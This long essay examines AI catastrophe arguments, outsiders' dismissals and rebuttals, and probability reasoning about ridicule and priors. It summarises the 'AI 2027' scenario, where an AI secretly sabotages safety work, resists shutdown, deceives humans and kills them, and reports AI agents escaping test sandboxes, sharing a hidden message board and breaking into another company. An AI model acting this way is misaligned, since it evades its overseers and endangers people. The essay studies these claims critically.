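# Dismissing AI catastrophe scenarios and arguing against them from history

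## The catastrophe claim and the outsiders who answer it

Some people warn that AI far more capable than today's systems could kill most or all of humanity or permanently take control from it. A *catastrophe scenario* is an account of how this could happen. For years such scenarios circulated mainly among AI researchers and a few philosophers and bloggers. Since 2023 several people who built leading AI systems have publicly endorsed them, and a much wider group of psychologists, historians, economists, journalists and politicians has begun to reply. Some laugh at the scenarios, some explain why people worry about them, and some argue that AI will turn out like earlier technologies.

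### The claim in five premises

Writers on the subject cut up the argument differently, but most versions depend on all five of these premises:

1. AI systems come to surpass people at the kinds of work that confer power, such as research, planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. The goals of such systems are hard to specify. Developers do not write a modern system's goals line by line. They train a neural network by rewarding outputs that score well, and a system that is honest can earn the same score as one that only appears honest.
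3. Most goals reward keeping power and resources. A system that someone has switched off finishes nothing, and money, computers and influence help with almost any task. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
4. People fail to correct the system in time. They may not notice the problem, or they may notice it and carry on because a rival would overtake them if they stopped.
5. The result is irreversible. After a plane crash, investigators find the fault and the next plane is safer. Nobody can do that after extinction, or after a loss of control that the AI is able to enforce.

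The list does not include malice. In *Will AI Kill You?*, the journalist Jesse Singal repeats the standard example of a machine that pursues its goal of making paperclips by turning the whole universe into paperclips, including people, without any hostility toward them.

A separate claim is that people could do enormous harm with AI, on purpose or through carelessness. At the think tank RAND, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, ran ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and subject experts. The participants faced an AI-generated virus that escapes by accident and starts a pandemic while governments and other groups race to build similar weapons. This danger comes from what people choose to make with AI and does not depend on premises 2 and 3, so refuting those premises does not refute the misuse scenario. Showing that terrorists could not make the virus would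 not refute the five premises either.

### The "race" ending of *AI 2027*

The April 2025 scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the premises. It runs month by month through 2027 and then year by year to 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland is a forecaster with a strong tournament record. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The psychologist Steven Pinker criticized the scenario in autumn 2026.

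The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up AI research. By September 2027 its newest system, Agent-4, is better at this research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it run at about fifty times human speed (premise 1). Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases. As a result, Agent-4 has a drive to succeed and to push AI forward, and treats the company's written rules as an annoyance (premise 2). It also has a drive to gain influence and avoid shutdown (premise 3).

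OpenBrain then catches Agent-4 while testing it with an older system, Agent-3. Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some safety tasks, which suggests that Agent-4 has been secretly sabotaging that work. The company's safety researchers explain their concerns in a memo, and a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. A joint committee of company leaders and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with a Chinese competitor two months behind (premise 4).

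Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's goals. Agent-5 wins over officials mainly by being useful to them. In 2028 it directs a military and industrial build-up that produces a million robots a month by the end of the year. In 2029 the American and Chinese systems agree on a joint successor, which they present to humans as a peace deal. In mid-2030 this successor finds the remaining people in its way. It infects nearly everyone with biological weapons that spread unnoticed, then triggers the weapons with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors.

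A story this specific is almost certain to be wrong in its details, since each one is another thing that has to come true, and a vivid ending can make readers forget this. AI 2027 concedes that its forecast is much less grounded after 2026, and that the climb from good AI engineers to systems that beat all humans at everything could go up to five times slower or faster. It invites critics to write their own version from the place where the story first goes wrong, which is fair and also useful, because it gives them definite steps to attack. It also includes a second, "slowdown" ending in which the committee stops in time and humans keep control. Even there, a handful of executives and officials end up with power over everyone else, a danger that the *Summary* lists separately from misaligned goals.

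The year in the title has caused confusion. A forecaster's *modal* year is the single year she thinks most likely. Her *median* is the date by which she gives the event a 50% chance. If she also thinks the event could easily take decades, the median falls later than the mode. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), a post by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, 2027 was the authors' modal year. Their medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches top human experts across intellectual work) were later, at 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Several newspapers compared the old mode with newer medians and so overstated the change. The medians had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, respectively, by January 2026, before shortening again that spring. The group admits that it had not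 displayed its original medians very prominently. But it never confidently predicted catastrophe by January 2028, so the world's survival to that date would not refute its forecast.

### How the claim reached the public

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on the social platform X that he was resigning from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He had worked there for a few months after three years at its rival OpenAI, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, *'Gambling with our lives'*, 2026). Superintelligence means AI far beyond human ability in practically every field.

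Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the problem of making an AI's goals match what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, in a post that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduced. He put the chance of this above 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. People who repeat the number often leave out two qualifications. Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* pointed out that the estimate was Hubinger's own, not the company's. He also rated the risk from existing models as "low", according to the account that Nairobi Law Monthly carried; he was worried about later systems that improve themselves.

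The five premises help show what someone must believe to accept a figure like 10%. If they describe the only route to catastrophe, its probability is the product of the five premises' probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier premises hold. Giving each premise 63% yields about 10%, while 90% each yields 59% and 50% each yields 3%. Two people who differ only moderately on each premise can therefore reach very different estimates. Hubinger may not have reached his estimate this way, and his ten-year limit makes the premises harder to satisfy, since everything has to happen by 2036.

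Little in the warning was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier safety-related departures or mass statements since 2023, including a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing development. But Coxon's post passed 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024. Politicians also reacted quickly. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, promised a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg attributes the stronger reaction partly to timing. Public opinion had turned against data centers earlier in the year, and over the summer, as Huamani recalls, OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models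 had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems.

Skeptics argued instead that AI companies advertise the danger of their products to make them look all-powerful. Coxon denied that his post was a "marketing stunt", and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested. The charge therefore fits him poorly where Anthropic is concerned, but he still owned a stake in OpenAI. He did not promise to give the stake's value to AI safety organizations until November, after some public ridicule.

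The posts lacked argument. Their most widely shared sentences assert premise 1 (superhuman systems are coming soon) and something close to premise 2 (nobody knows how to align them), with little support for either. Axios urged its readers to take the warnings seriously but, in the same article, called them impossible to validate or appraise. Many of the people who responded in September were therefore responding to a report of what insiders believe, and had not necessarily seen the reasoning behind it.

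### Outsiders, dismissals and rebuttals

*Outsiders* are people whose expertise is not AI research or AI safety. The category is blurry, since Cal Newport, a prominent critic of the warnings, is a computer scientist as well as a podcaster. Outsiders also often repeat claims made by AI researchers who doubt the danger, such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who thinks that today's language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. An expert's opinion cited this way is worth about as much as the reasons given with it. In a *New York Times* column, Newport cited Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, as a calmer voice, and Singal objects that hardly anyone has more to lose from an AI scare than Huang. The alarmed side does the same thing when it cites the 10 to 20% estimate of the risk from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak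 about it, without giving his reasons.

None of this disqualifies outsiders. Premises 1 and 2 are largely technical, but premise 4 is about companies, governments and rivalries, which a historian or an economist may well know more about than an engineer.

A *dismissal* rejects a claim without saying which of its premises is false or why. The technology critic Paris Marx has called apocalypse scenarios a "science fictional storyline" that serves to hype AI companies' products, as Wennerberg (2026) reports in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* Marx identifies who might profit from the story but disputes none of the five premises, so the other side has no specific objection to answer. A *rebuttal* names a premise and gives reasons or evidence against it. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote one in July 2025, *My response to AI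 2027* (Buterin, 2025). He disputes the step where the AI kills everyone with biological weapons, objecting that the scenario gives AI superpowers to only one side. If technology advances that far in a few years, he argues, the defenders will have it as well. Kokotajlo and his co-authors have a possible answer, since in their story the AI has captured the government by then, and Buterin could reply to that.

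A careful rebuttal can be mistaken, and a dismissal can be right without refuting anything. For example, someone who throws away a letter announcing a lottery win hasn't shown that the letter is false, but they lose nothing by ignoring it.

The *continuity argument* is the argument that AI will probably follow the pattern of earlier technologies, so a sudden break or catastrophe is unlikely. People can use it to dismiss catastrophe scenarios or to argue against them. Someone who shows that inventions spread slowly enough for societies to fix the faults in them has given a reason against premise 4, but someone who only remarks that people once feared trains has not given one yet.

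### Priors, base rates and likelihood ratios

Arguments from history are arguments about probability, and they often use four probability terms. Suppose a driver is about to start a 300-mile trip when the engine warning light comes on, and wants to know how likely the car is to break down on the way.

Suppose one in 200 past trips of this length ended in a breakdown. That frequency is the *base rate*, and the set of past trips it comes from is the *reference class*. Her *prior*, the probability she assigns to a breakdown before taking the light into account, is therefore 0.5%, or odds of 1 to 199. Suppose also that the light comes on in 60% of trips that end in a breakdown and 3% of those that don't. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false, here 60 divided by 3, or 20. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 199, a probability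 of about 9%. The car will probably be fine, but she should still have someone look at it.

But her car is fifteen years old and has missed two services. Suppose one in 20 trips in cars like that ends in a breakdown. The prior odds are then 1 to 19, and the same light raises them to 20 to 19, a probability of 51%. Both reference classes describe her car accurately. If an app on her phone also shows an engine warning, she learns nothing more, because the app reads the same sensor.

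Those replying to Coxon immediately had to decide which reference class he belonged to. The commentator Andrew Doyle (2026), in *Will AI kill us all?*, considered grouping him with failed prophets such as Guy McPherson, an ecology professor who predicted that no humans would be left by 2026, or with the Luddites, who smashed machines during the industrial revolution. Doyle chose expert insiders, because Coxon had helped to build the systems in question. That class has no agreed base rate, and at least one of its members appears to have been wrong. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, remembers hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

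The likelihood ratio is just as contested. A hundred million views are weak evidence because, as Lichtenberg notes, a chain reaction of sharing can amplify a false warning as readily as a true one. Several warnings from colleagues at one company may not be independent evidence. Newport goes further in the column that Singal quotes, arguing that apocalyptic talk is simply how Rationalists, members of a movement for clearer reasoning that overlaps heavily with AI safety, "always think about A.I." In effect, he claims that they would give the same warnings whether or not the danger was real, which would put the ratio close to 1. That may be true of lifelong believers, but it is less true of Hinton, who used to think general AI was decades away and changed his mind. Even a ratio of exactly 1 would leave the prior unchanged, so a critic who has shown that the warnings carry no information still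 needs to get a prior from a reference class or from the premises themselves.

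## Ridicule and the refusal to engage

### Specimens from 2015 to 2026

People were laughing at AI catastrophe scenarios long before ChatGPT. In 2015 Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, said he did not work on keeping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. His joke does contain an argument, that the danger is too distant to be worth working on. That argument is only about timing, so it needs checking again as the technology improves. About a year later, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* contrasted "Hollywood's dark vision" of machines taking over with how little AI could yet do.

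At that time, experts often laughed at outsiders who worried about AI. In Readly's *Facing AI extinction* (2023), a *New Scientist* essay, an AI researcher recalls that his field was too quick to call these outsiders ignorant and their worries science fiction. He had assumed that his colleagues had good reasons not to worry, but after ten years in the field he thought the reasons were mainly cultural and that many of them did not know the arguments.

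The labels have changed little since. In *Apocalyptomania*, the philosopher Don Howard compares the alarm to that of Chicken Little, who feels an acorn hit his head and concludes that the sky is falling. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport mocks the idea but still wants the government to step in, because he finds the people at the AI companies "far too weird" to reform themselves.

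In a November 2026 essay, Wennerberg recalls asking at a talk for Paris Marx's book *Hyperscale* why the activists who fear extinction and the people who protest against data centers have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed, and he concludes that very few people outside a small community take warnings of extinction very seriously. The laugh is weak evidence for this. His question was about a split between two movements, so it isn't clear what people found funny, and the audience at a left-wing tech critic's book talk doesn't represent the public. In a September Politico poll, 63% of Americans said that AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, a result that Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026) reports with some regret.

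Politicians gave some of the shortest answers. When reporters asked President Trump on September 10, 2026 about concerns that AI could cause human extinction, he replied "No, I don't have any" and said he was worried about losing to China (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). Four days later, in a series of posts collected in Hindustan Times' *‘Will be bigger than internet’*, he declared himself "the Hoax Buster" and ranked the idea of an AI takeover as wilder than the "Global Warming Scam". He also promised the All-In Summit, a technology conference, that robots would not take over the world. HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax* objects that this addresses the plot of *The Terminator*, whereas the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had been worrying about AI that seizes control of the internet or gives one country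 or group an unfair advantage.

House Speaker Mike Johnson tried to explain what the president meant. "We've all seen this movie before", he told reporters, in remarks quoted by Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*, and "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years". Johnson may well be right, but he was denying a certainty that Hubinger had not claimed. Hubinger had put the risk at a little over 10%, so he would probably agree that people are likely to survive.

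Other politicians took the subject seriously but said little more about it. Asked in December 2026 about an expert kept up at night by the possibility of extinction, the British AI minister Kanishka Narayan said "I'm incredibly worried about it", as LBC's *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction* reports. He then turned to the need to build more technology in Britain. Like Trump, he gave no reasons, so his answer doesn't help a listener judge whether the danger is real. Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister in Australia, did give a reason in a speech previewed in Michael West Media's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans*. He mentions AI that goes rogue "in the science-fiction sense" and a second danger, that a government or company with far superior AI could escape every normal check on its power.

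### The case for not engaging

Refusing to engage can be sensible, because checking a strange claim properly takes hours or weeks, most such claims are false, and there are far more of them than anyone has time to check.

A person who does make the time may still be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one. Scott Alexander described this in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex that he first posted in 2013. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic disasters, and found him obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed just as obviously correct, then the replies to them, and so on for several rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks. They were all persuasive but contradicted each other, so some persuasive arguments had to be false, and he could not tell which. He decided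 to believe the professors of archaeology. In the terms used above, if false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should keep his prior.

Alexander limits this policy to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He also admits that only people who don't follow it can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong. The policy is harder to apply to AI because the experts disagree, so someone who wants to defer to them needs some grounds for choosing between Hinton and LeCun. A reader who can't judge the arguments for catastrophe can't judge the arguments against it either, so under this policy a clever reassurance shouldn't change her mind.

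In *Superintelligence*, a talk to web developers in Zagreb in October 2016 that is published on his site Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski defended a bolder version. He imagines people in robes and beads coming to your door to say that a UFO will arrive in two years and that humanity must prepare. They answer every question, and after an hour you are convinced. Cegłowski calls this the inside view. From the outside, you can see that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you recognize from experience that they are a cult. He thinks you should trust the outside view, and he lists the features of AI alarm that remind him of a religion: the promise of immortality, the call to act now, and the need for money.

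Besides taking the outside view, Cegłowski spends much of the talk rebutting the argument's premises, though in a jokey way. Against the idea that superior intelligence confers power (premise 1), he points out that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, and that in the 1930s the Australian army took machine guns to the emus and lost. Against the idea that most goals lead to a search for power (premise 3), he describes his old roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay around playing *World of Warcraft*. The animal examples are weaker than they look. People who can't persuade a cat still get it to the vet, and hunters had wiped out the small emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island a century before the army's defeat. The roommate is a better example, because he shows that someone can be intelligent without being ambitious. But a company that trains an AI to finish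 long and difficult tasks is selecting against that kind of idleness.

His outside view works only if the features he lists are less common among people who turn out to be right. Urgency may not be, since someone who has found a real danger will also say that you must act now, and may also ask for money. Wennerberg, writing ten years later, is instead put off by safety researchers who discuss the end of the world in dry, guarded prose, and he asks why they have so much trouble convincing people that they mean it. If critics take passion as a sign of a cult and calm as a sign of insincerity, they will count any manner against the claim, so the speaker's manner is almost no evidence of whether the claim is true.

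Cegłowski opens his talk with an example that helps his opponents more than him. Before the first atomic test in 1945, somebody asked whether the bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and physicists at Los Alamos calculated that the margin of safety was satisfactory. Cegłowski says they could trust the answer because they understood nuclear reactions well, whereas nobody understands minds. This is a fair distinction, but if it means nobody can do the same calculation for AI, it gives no reason to assume the answer would be reassuring.

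Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended the talk again in June 2026 and quoted his line that AI risk is "completely inaccessible to experiment", but left out the words that follow, "given our current technology". The omission matters because by 2026 researchers could test some parts of the scenario on real systems. A month after the recommendation, according to HotHardware, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation got around the barriers meant to isolate them from each other and shared a hidden message board.

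The best philosophical defense of refusal comes from G. E. Moore. If an argument is valid, you can't consistently accept all of its premises and reject its conclusion, but you can reject a premise instead of accepting the conclusion. In the 1940s Moore considered a skeptical argument that he could not know for certain that he was holding a pencil. He replied that he was surer that he did know this than he was of any of the premises, let alone all of them together, so at least one premise had to be false even if he could not say which. David Lewis met a wordless form of this reply. He held that every possible world is as real as ours, including worlds with talking donkeys, and he complained of getting many incredulous stares and few arguments. He nevertheless accepted, in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), that a clash with common opinion counts against a theory, though he thought the benefits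 of his own theory outweighed it.

Anyone who uses Moore's reversal still has to think about the premises. Suppose a woman is 99.9% sure that the five premises won't all come true. The probabilities she gives them have to multiply to 0.1% or less. If she doubts all five equally, she can give each about 25% at most. If she finds four of them 80% likely, she can give the fifth about 0.24% at most, or roughly one in 400. She may not know where the mistake is, but if she can't find that much doubt somewhere in the list, her 99.9% is too high.

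Her certainty also has a different source from Moore's. He could see and feel the pencil, but nobody can observe the next fifty years. A person who is sure that humanity will survive them must be inferring this, usually from the fact that humanity has survived so far.

### How much a laugh is worth

Even someone who never reads the arguments notices that other people ridicule them, and that ridicule may be evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 startling claims come out in a year, that 20 of them are true, and that people ridicule 80% of the false ones, or 784. The value of ridicule as evidence then depends on how often people also ridicule the true claims.

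| Share of true claims that people ridicule | True claims ridiculed | Chance that a ridiculed claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 2.0% |
| 60% | 12 | 1.5% |
| 10% | 2 | 0.25% |

The laughter is worthless as evidence in the first row because the chance was already 2%. In the second row, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 80, or 0.75, so the laughter lowers the chance only slightly. The third row is the only one where ridicule changes the chance much.

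People who mock these claims will probably not notice which row they are in. In the second row, 98.5% of the claims they mock are false, compared with 98% if they mocked claims at random, but they may still put their record down to good judgment.

Ridicule is informative when the people laughing know something that separates true claims from false ones. Engineers laugh at perpetual motion machines but not at a heat pump that delivers three units of heat for every unit of electricity, although most people would find both equally implausible. People who laugh at whatever sounds strange would laugh at both, so their laughter doesn't help distinguish true claims from false ones. The idea that AI could kill everyone sounds strange whether or not it's true. And if one group laughs because it heard another group laughing, its laughter adds hardly any evidence.

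### Moonshine and asteroids

Defenders of strange ideas like to tell stories about experts who ridiculed ideas that turned out to be right. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most famous nuclear physicist of his day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in *The Times*, was annoyed by it, and within weeks had thought of a nuclear chain reaction. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction nine years later.

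But Rutherford also argued, correctly, that firing protons at atoms used far more energy than it released. His mistake was to assume that the methods he knew were the only ones possible. He had not considered a reaction in which each split atom sets off the next. Cegłowski made a similar argument in 2016 when he said that existing neural networks have no part that a machine could repeatedly adjust to make itself smarter. Such an argument can be correct about today's systems and still fail as a forecast.

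Asteroid research is a better example of plain ridicule. In the 1980s and early 1990s, astronomers who wanted to search for asteroids that might hit the Earth complained of a "giggle factor" because officials and journalists found the subject funny. The researchers had good evidence, including craters they could count and date, but most of the giggling stopped only after fragments of comet Shoemaker–Levy 9 struck Jupiter in July 1994 and left dark scars, some as wide as the Earth. Four years later NASA committed to finding 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer across, and by 2011 it had done so. None of those it found is on course to hit the Earth within the next century.

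The officials who laughed at the asteroid search were wrong to think it silly, though no large asteroid threatened them that year. Both sides of the AI debate can use this story. People alarmed about AI can say that a danger now taken seriously looked ridiculous until people saw an example of it. Skeptics can answer that astronomers could point to craters from past impacts, while nobody has found evidence of a civilization destroyed by its AI.

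Neither story shows how often ridicule is wrong. People remember Rutherford's remark because he was wrong, but nobody collects the thousands of cases in which a physicist dismissed an idea and was right. More cases like Rutherford's would not help, because they would be selected in the same way. To fill in the table above with real numbers, a historian would have to collect all the startling claims from, say, the newspapers of 1933 without knowing how they turned out, record which ones people ridiculed, and only then check which were true. Without such a study, the vindicated cranks show only that ridicule is sometimes wrong.

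### When a film plot is a reason

In *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, published in his newsletter Understanding AI in August 2024, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee used the comparison with films as an argument rather than just a label. Lee thinks it is silly to dismiss AI catastrophe scenarios as science fiction, since self-driving cars and talking computers were science fiction a generation ago. But he objects that the scenarios often simplify events in the same ways films do.

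Films often show a single moment that changes everything. In *The Imitation Game*, Alan Turing has an idea in a bar, runs back to his machine and cracks the German code within minutes. The real work took months and thousands of people. Lee sees the same shortcut in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), where an AI might improve itself from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or even minutes. Lee compares this with how companies build AI. Meta used its own models for more than 30 steps in preparing the data for Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, so AI was already helping to build AI, but no such leap followed. The number of people credited grew from about 170 for Llama 2 to 736 for Llama 3.1.

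Films also tend to give special powers to a single character, such as Spider-Man. Lee replies that when a company releases a model, millions of customers get their own copies, so a person threatened by one AI can ask another for help. Finally, films turn machines into characters with ambitions of their own. Lee expects people to give AI systems control over small decisions and keep the large ones for themselves.

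Lee's article is therefore a rebuttal that other people can check. *AI 2027*, which came out eight months later, avoids some of the conventions he describes. Its AI improves over months and works as many copies. But the story still depends on one committee vote, which is the sort of scene Lee distrusts.

The July 2026 incident weakens Lee's last two points. He imagined a science chatbot suggesting that its user hack into someone else's data center, and wrote that there would be no reason to give it the power to do this itself. In the incident, OpenAI agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, though nobody had decided to let them. The message board also bears on his argument about separate copies, since these copies were supposed to be separate. However, they were all working for one company on one evaluation, so the incident doesn't show that a customer's assistant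 would side with a stranger's. Lee may still be right about most of this, and his case is specific enough for a reader to see which parts have weakened, which isn't possible with a dismissal like "it sounds like a film".

### Heuristics that almost always work

A person who has seen many scares come to nothing may simply decide that the next one will too. *Heuristics That Almost Always Work* (Alexander, 2022) examines rules like this. In one example, a guard at a pillow store stops checking noises at night because they are almost always the wind. He is right 99.9% of the time, but Alexander points out that the store could replace him with a rock with "THERE ARE NO ROBBERS" written on it. Alexander says the same about a doctor who tells every patient to take two aspirin and a futurist who answers every prediction of change with "no it won't".

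The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Rock is Strong*) thinks Alexander is unfair to the rocks. By his reckoning, the doctor sees 160,000 patients in a forty-year career. If she misses three cancers, one of them untreatable, she loses one treatable patient for every 80,000 she sees, and she spares the others a lot of fright and needless tests. He adds that she isn't really a rock, because she would notice a huge growth on somebody's nose, just as the guard would get up if he heard glass breaking. Mowshowitz is harder on the futurist, who gives every upheaval a probability of almost zero and so does terribly under any proper scoring of forecasts once one happens.

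This defense works for the doctor because her mistakes are rare and each one kills a single patient. If a mistake could kill everyone, the same error rate is much harder to accept. Cegłowski would object that AI alarmists are always multiplying enormous stakes by tiny probabilities, which can justify almost anything. He is right to distrust that reasoning when the probability is one in a billion, but his objection is a poor answer to people who put it at 10%. They may be badly wrong, but showing that requires arguing about the probability.

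Alexander's last example is a queen who rules an island with a volcano. The volcano has a one in 1,000 chance of erupting each year, and there are faint warning signs. Some of her advisers study the lava honestly and sometimes raise a false alarm. The others belong to a secret cult and consult a rock with "THE VOLCANO IS NOT ERUPTING" written on it. The queen punishes the honest advisers after each false alarm, so the cult gains influence. Soon many experts are giving her the same reassurance, which she mistakes for independent opinions. If she reigns for forty years, there is a 96% chance that the volcano never erupts and she dies convinced the cultists were the better scientists. Advisers who announced an eruption every year would be no more useful than the cultists. She could learn more by asking each adviser, while the volcano is quiet, what change in the lava would change his answer.

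## Explaining the fear instead of answering it

The queen with the volcano could also have asked why her honest advisers kept warning her. Perhaps they enjoyed the attention, belonged to a fire-worshipping sect, or wanted the court to stop talking about the bad harvest. Even if she found out that all of this was true, she still wouldn't know whether the volcano was dangerous.

Many replies to the warnings of September 2026 explained the fear instead of answering it. Critics said that the fear of AI catastrophe is marketing for AI companies, the creed of a strange subculture, or a distraction from the harm AI already does. The science writer Philip Ball drew on these explanations in two essays that autumn. In the October essay, for Prospect, he writes that the real counter-argument "is not about the numbers or probabilities, but the framing", which openly sets aside the question of whether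 the warnings are true.

### Fear as a sales pitch

*The AI Doomers' Playbook*, which Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote for Techdirt in spring 2023, quotes the line "The paranoia is the marketing" without giving a source. Weiss-Blatt had collected remarks by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about how badly AI could go, including "lights out for all of us", and asked why anyone would talk about his own company that way. Her answer borrows from an older argument that people who accused Facebook of being able to sway any voter were repeating what it told advertisers. In the same way, she argues, a machine that might end the world sounds like a good investment. Critics call this "criti-hype". *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) defines the term as the use of exaggerated self-criticism to promote the power of technology, and applies it to Coxon and Hubinger.

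The companies' record gives the charge some support. In 2019 OpenAI announced that its model GPT-2, which was far simpler than ChatGPT, was too dangerous to release, and then released it months later. Dario Amodei was an executive there at the time. In April 2026 Anthropic, which he now runs, withheld its model Claude Mythos from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. A BBC article about this, which El Mostrador's *Por qué las grandes compañías de IA quieren que les tengamos miedo* (2026) carried in Spanish, quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor. She worries that people who hear about almost supernatural dangers will feel powerless, as if they could turn only to the companies themselves. Even Altman has complained about Anthropic's fear-based marketing, according to the Bulgarian version in Dnes.bg's *Защо компаниите, разработващи ИИ, искат да се страхувате от тях?*

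But a company can profit from a fear that is justified. Firms that sell smoke alarms want people to worry about house fires, which are a real danger. The Straits Times' *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, but it also calls the company's evidence about Mythos unsettling. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, guessed that Mythos was probably less dangerous than Anthropic claimed. His *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* passes on a friend's remark that outsiders can't separate real concern from advertising. Both articles conclude that governments need to check whether the concern is justified, and neither concludes that it is false.

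Some versions of the marketing charge include a claim that readers can check. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines a popular story about deception by GPT-4. OpenAI told the story in its GPT-4 system card, the document that describes a model's training and failures. According to the article, the card leaves out the prompts and interventions of the people running the test. If so, the story is weaker evidence that AI systems deceive people on their own initiative, whether OpenAI left out the details to advertise its product or just to save space.

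The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the best-known charge of self-interest in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He took his terms from Prohibition, when Baptists sincerely wanted to ban alcohol and bootleggers made money from the ban. He argues that some AI executives are bootleggers who hope regulation will protect them from start-ups and free software, and he applies the same label to many people who are paid to worry about AI. Weiss-Blatt similarly points out that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks, got 3.5 million of its 4 million euro budget for 2021 from Elon Musk's foundation. Andreessen also stands to gain from light regulation because his firm invests in AI companies, so readers who reject arguments because of the speaker's interests would have to reject his too.

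Andreessen thinks companies spread fear to get regulation, while critics such as Vallor's fellow skeptics in the BBC article think they do it to keep regulators away. Both could be right about different laws. A company might welcome expensive licenses for future superintelligence, which small rivals couldn't afford, and fight a copyright law that would cost it money now. But a critic who takes both support for a law and opposition to it as proof of the same scheme is no longer testing his theory.

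The marketing account also does not easily explain warnings from people who have nothing to sell. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, a year before OpenAI existed, so the companies may have spread the idea but did not invent it. Stuart Russell, one of the most prominent people warning about AI, is a professor at Berkeley. Hinton left Google to speak more freely, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Weiss-Blatt answers that for some people panic is the product. This could be true of a campaigner who lives on donations, but it is much less plausible for a professor with a secure job. It would also be odd for an industry to advertise its products as dangerous, since tobacco and energy companies spent decades claiming theirs were safer than they were.

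In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball says that he doesn't consider the warnings purely cynical and that he believes Coxon and Hubinger acted in good faith. He suggests, partly following the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, that alarm can work as salesmanship even when nobody intends it to. This is easier to defend than an accusation of cynicism, but it is a claim about the warnings' effects, and a true warning could have the same effects.

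### The machine god

The linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues describe a subculture that "fervently believes they are building a machine god, possibly a malevolent one". Their newsletter post, *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism* (Bender, Hanna and Muldowney, 2026), came out nine days after Coxon's resignation and was written for readers whose friends and relatives were getting anxious. LeCun had said in 2023 that "AI doomism" was becoming hard to distinguish from an apocalyptic religion. West Coast Stat Views' *AI doomsters and Dial F for Frankenstein* (2026) treats the debate as a sectarian quarrel between optimists, who expect a godlike machine to end all want, and pessimists, who expect it to exterminate them. An October article in Arc Digital says that the AI safety world has an unhealthy internal culture, "part of which sure looks like a sex cult".

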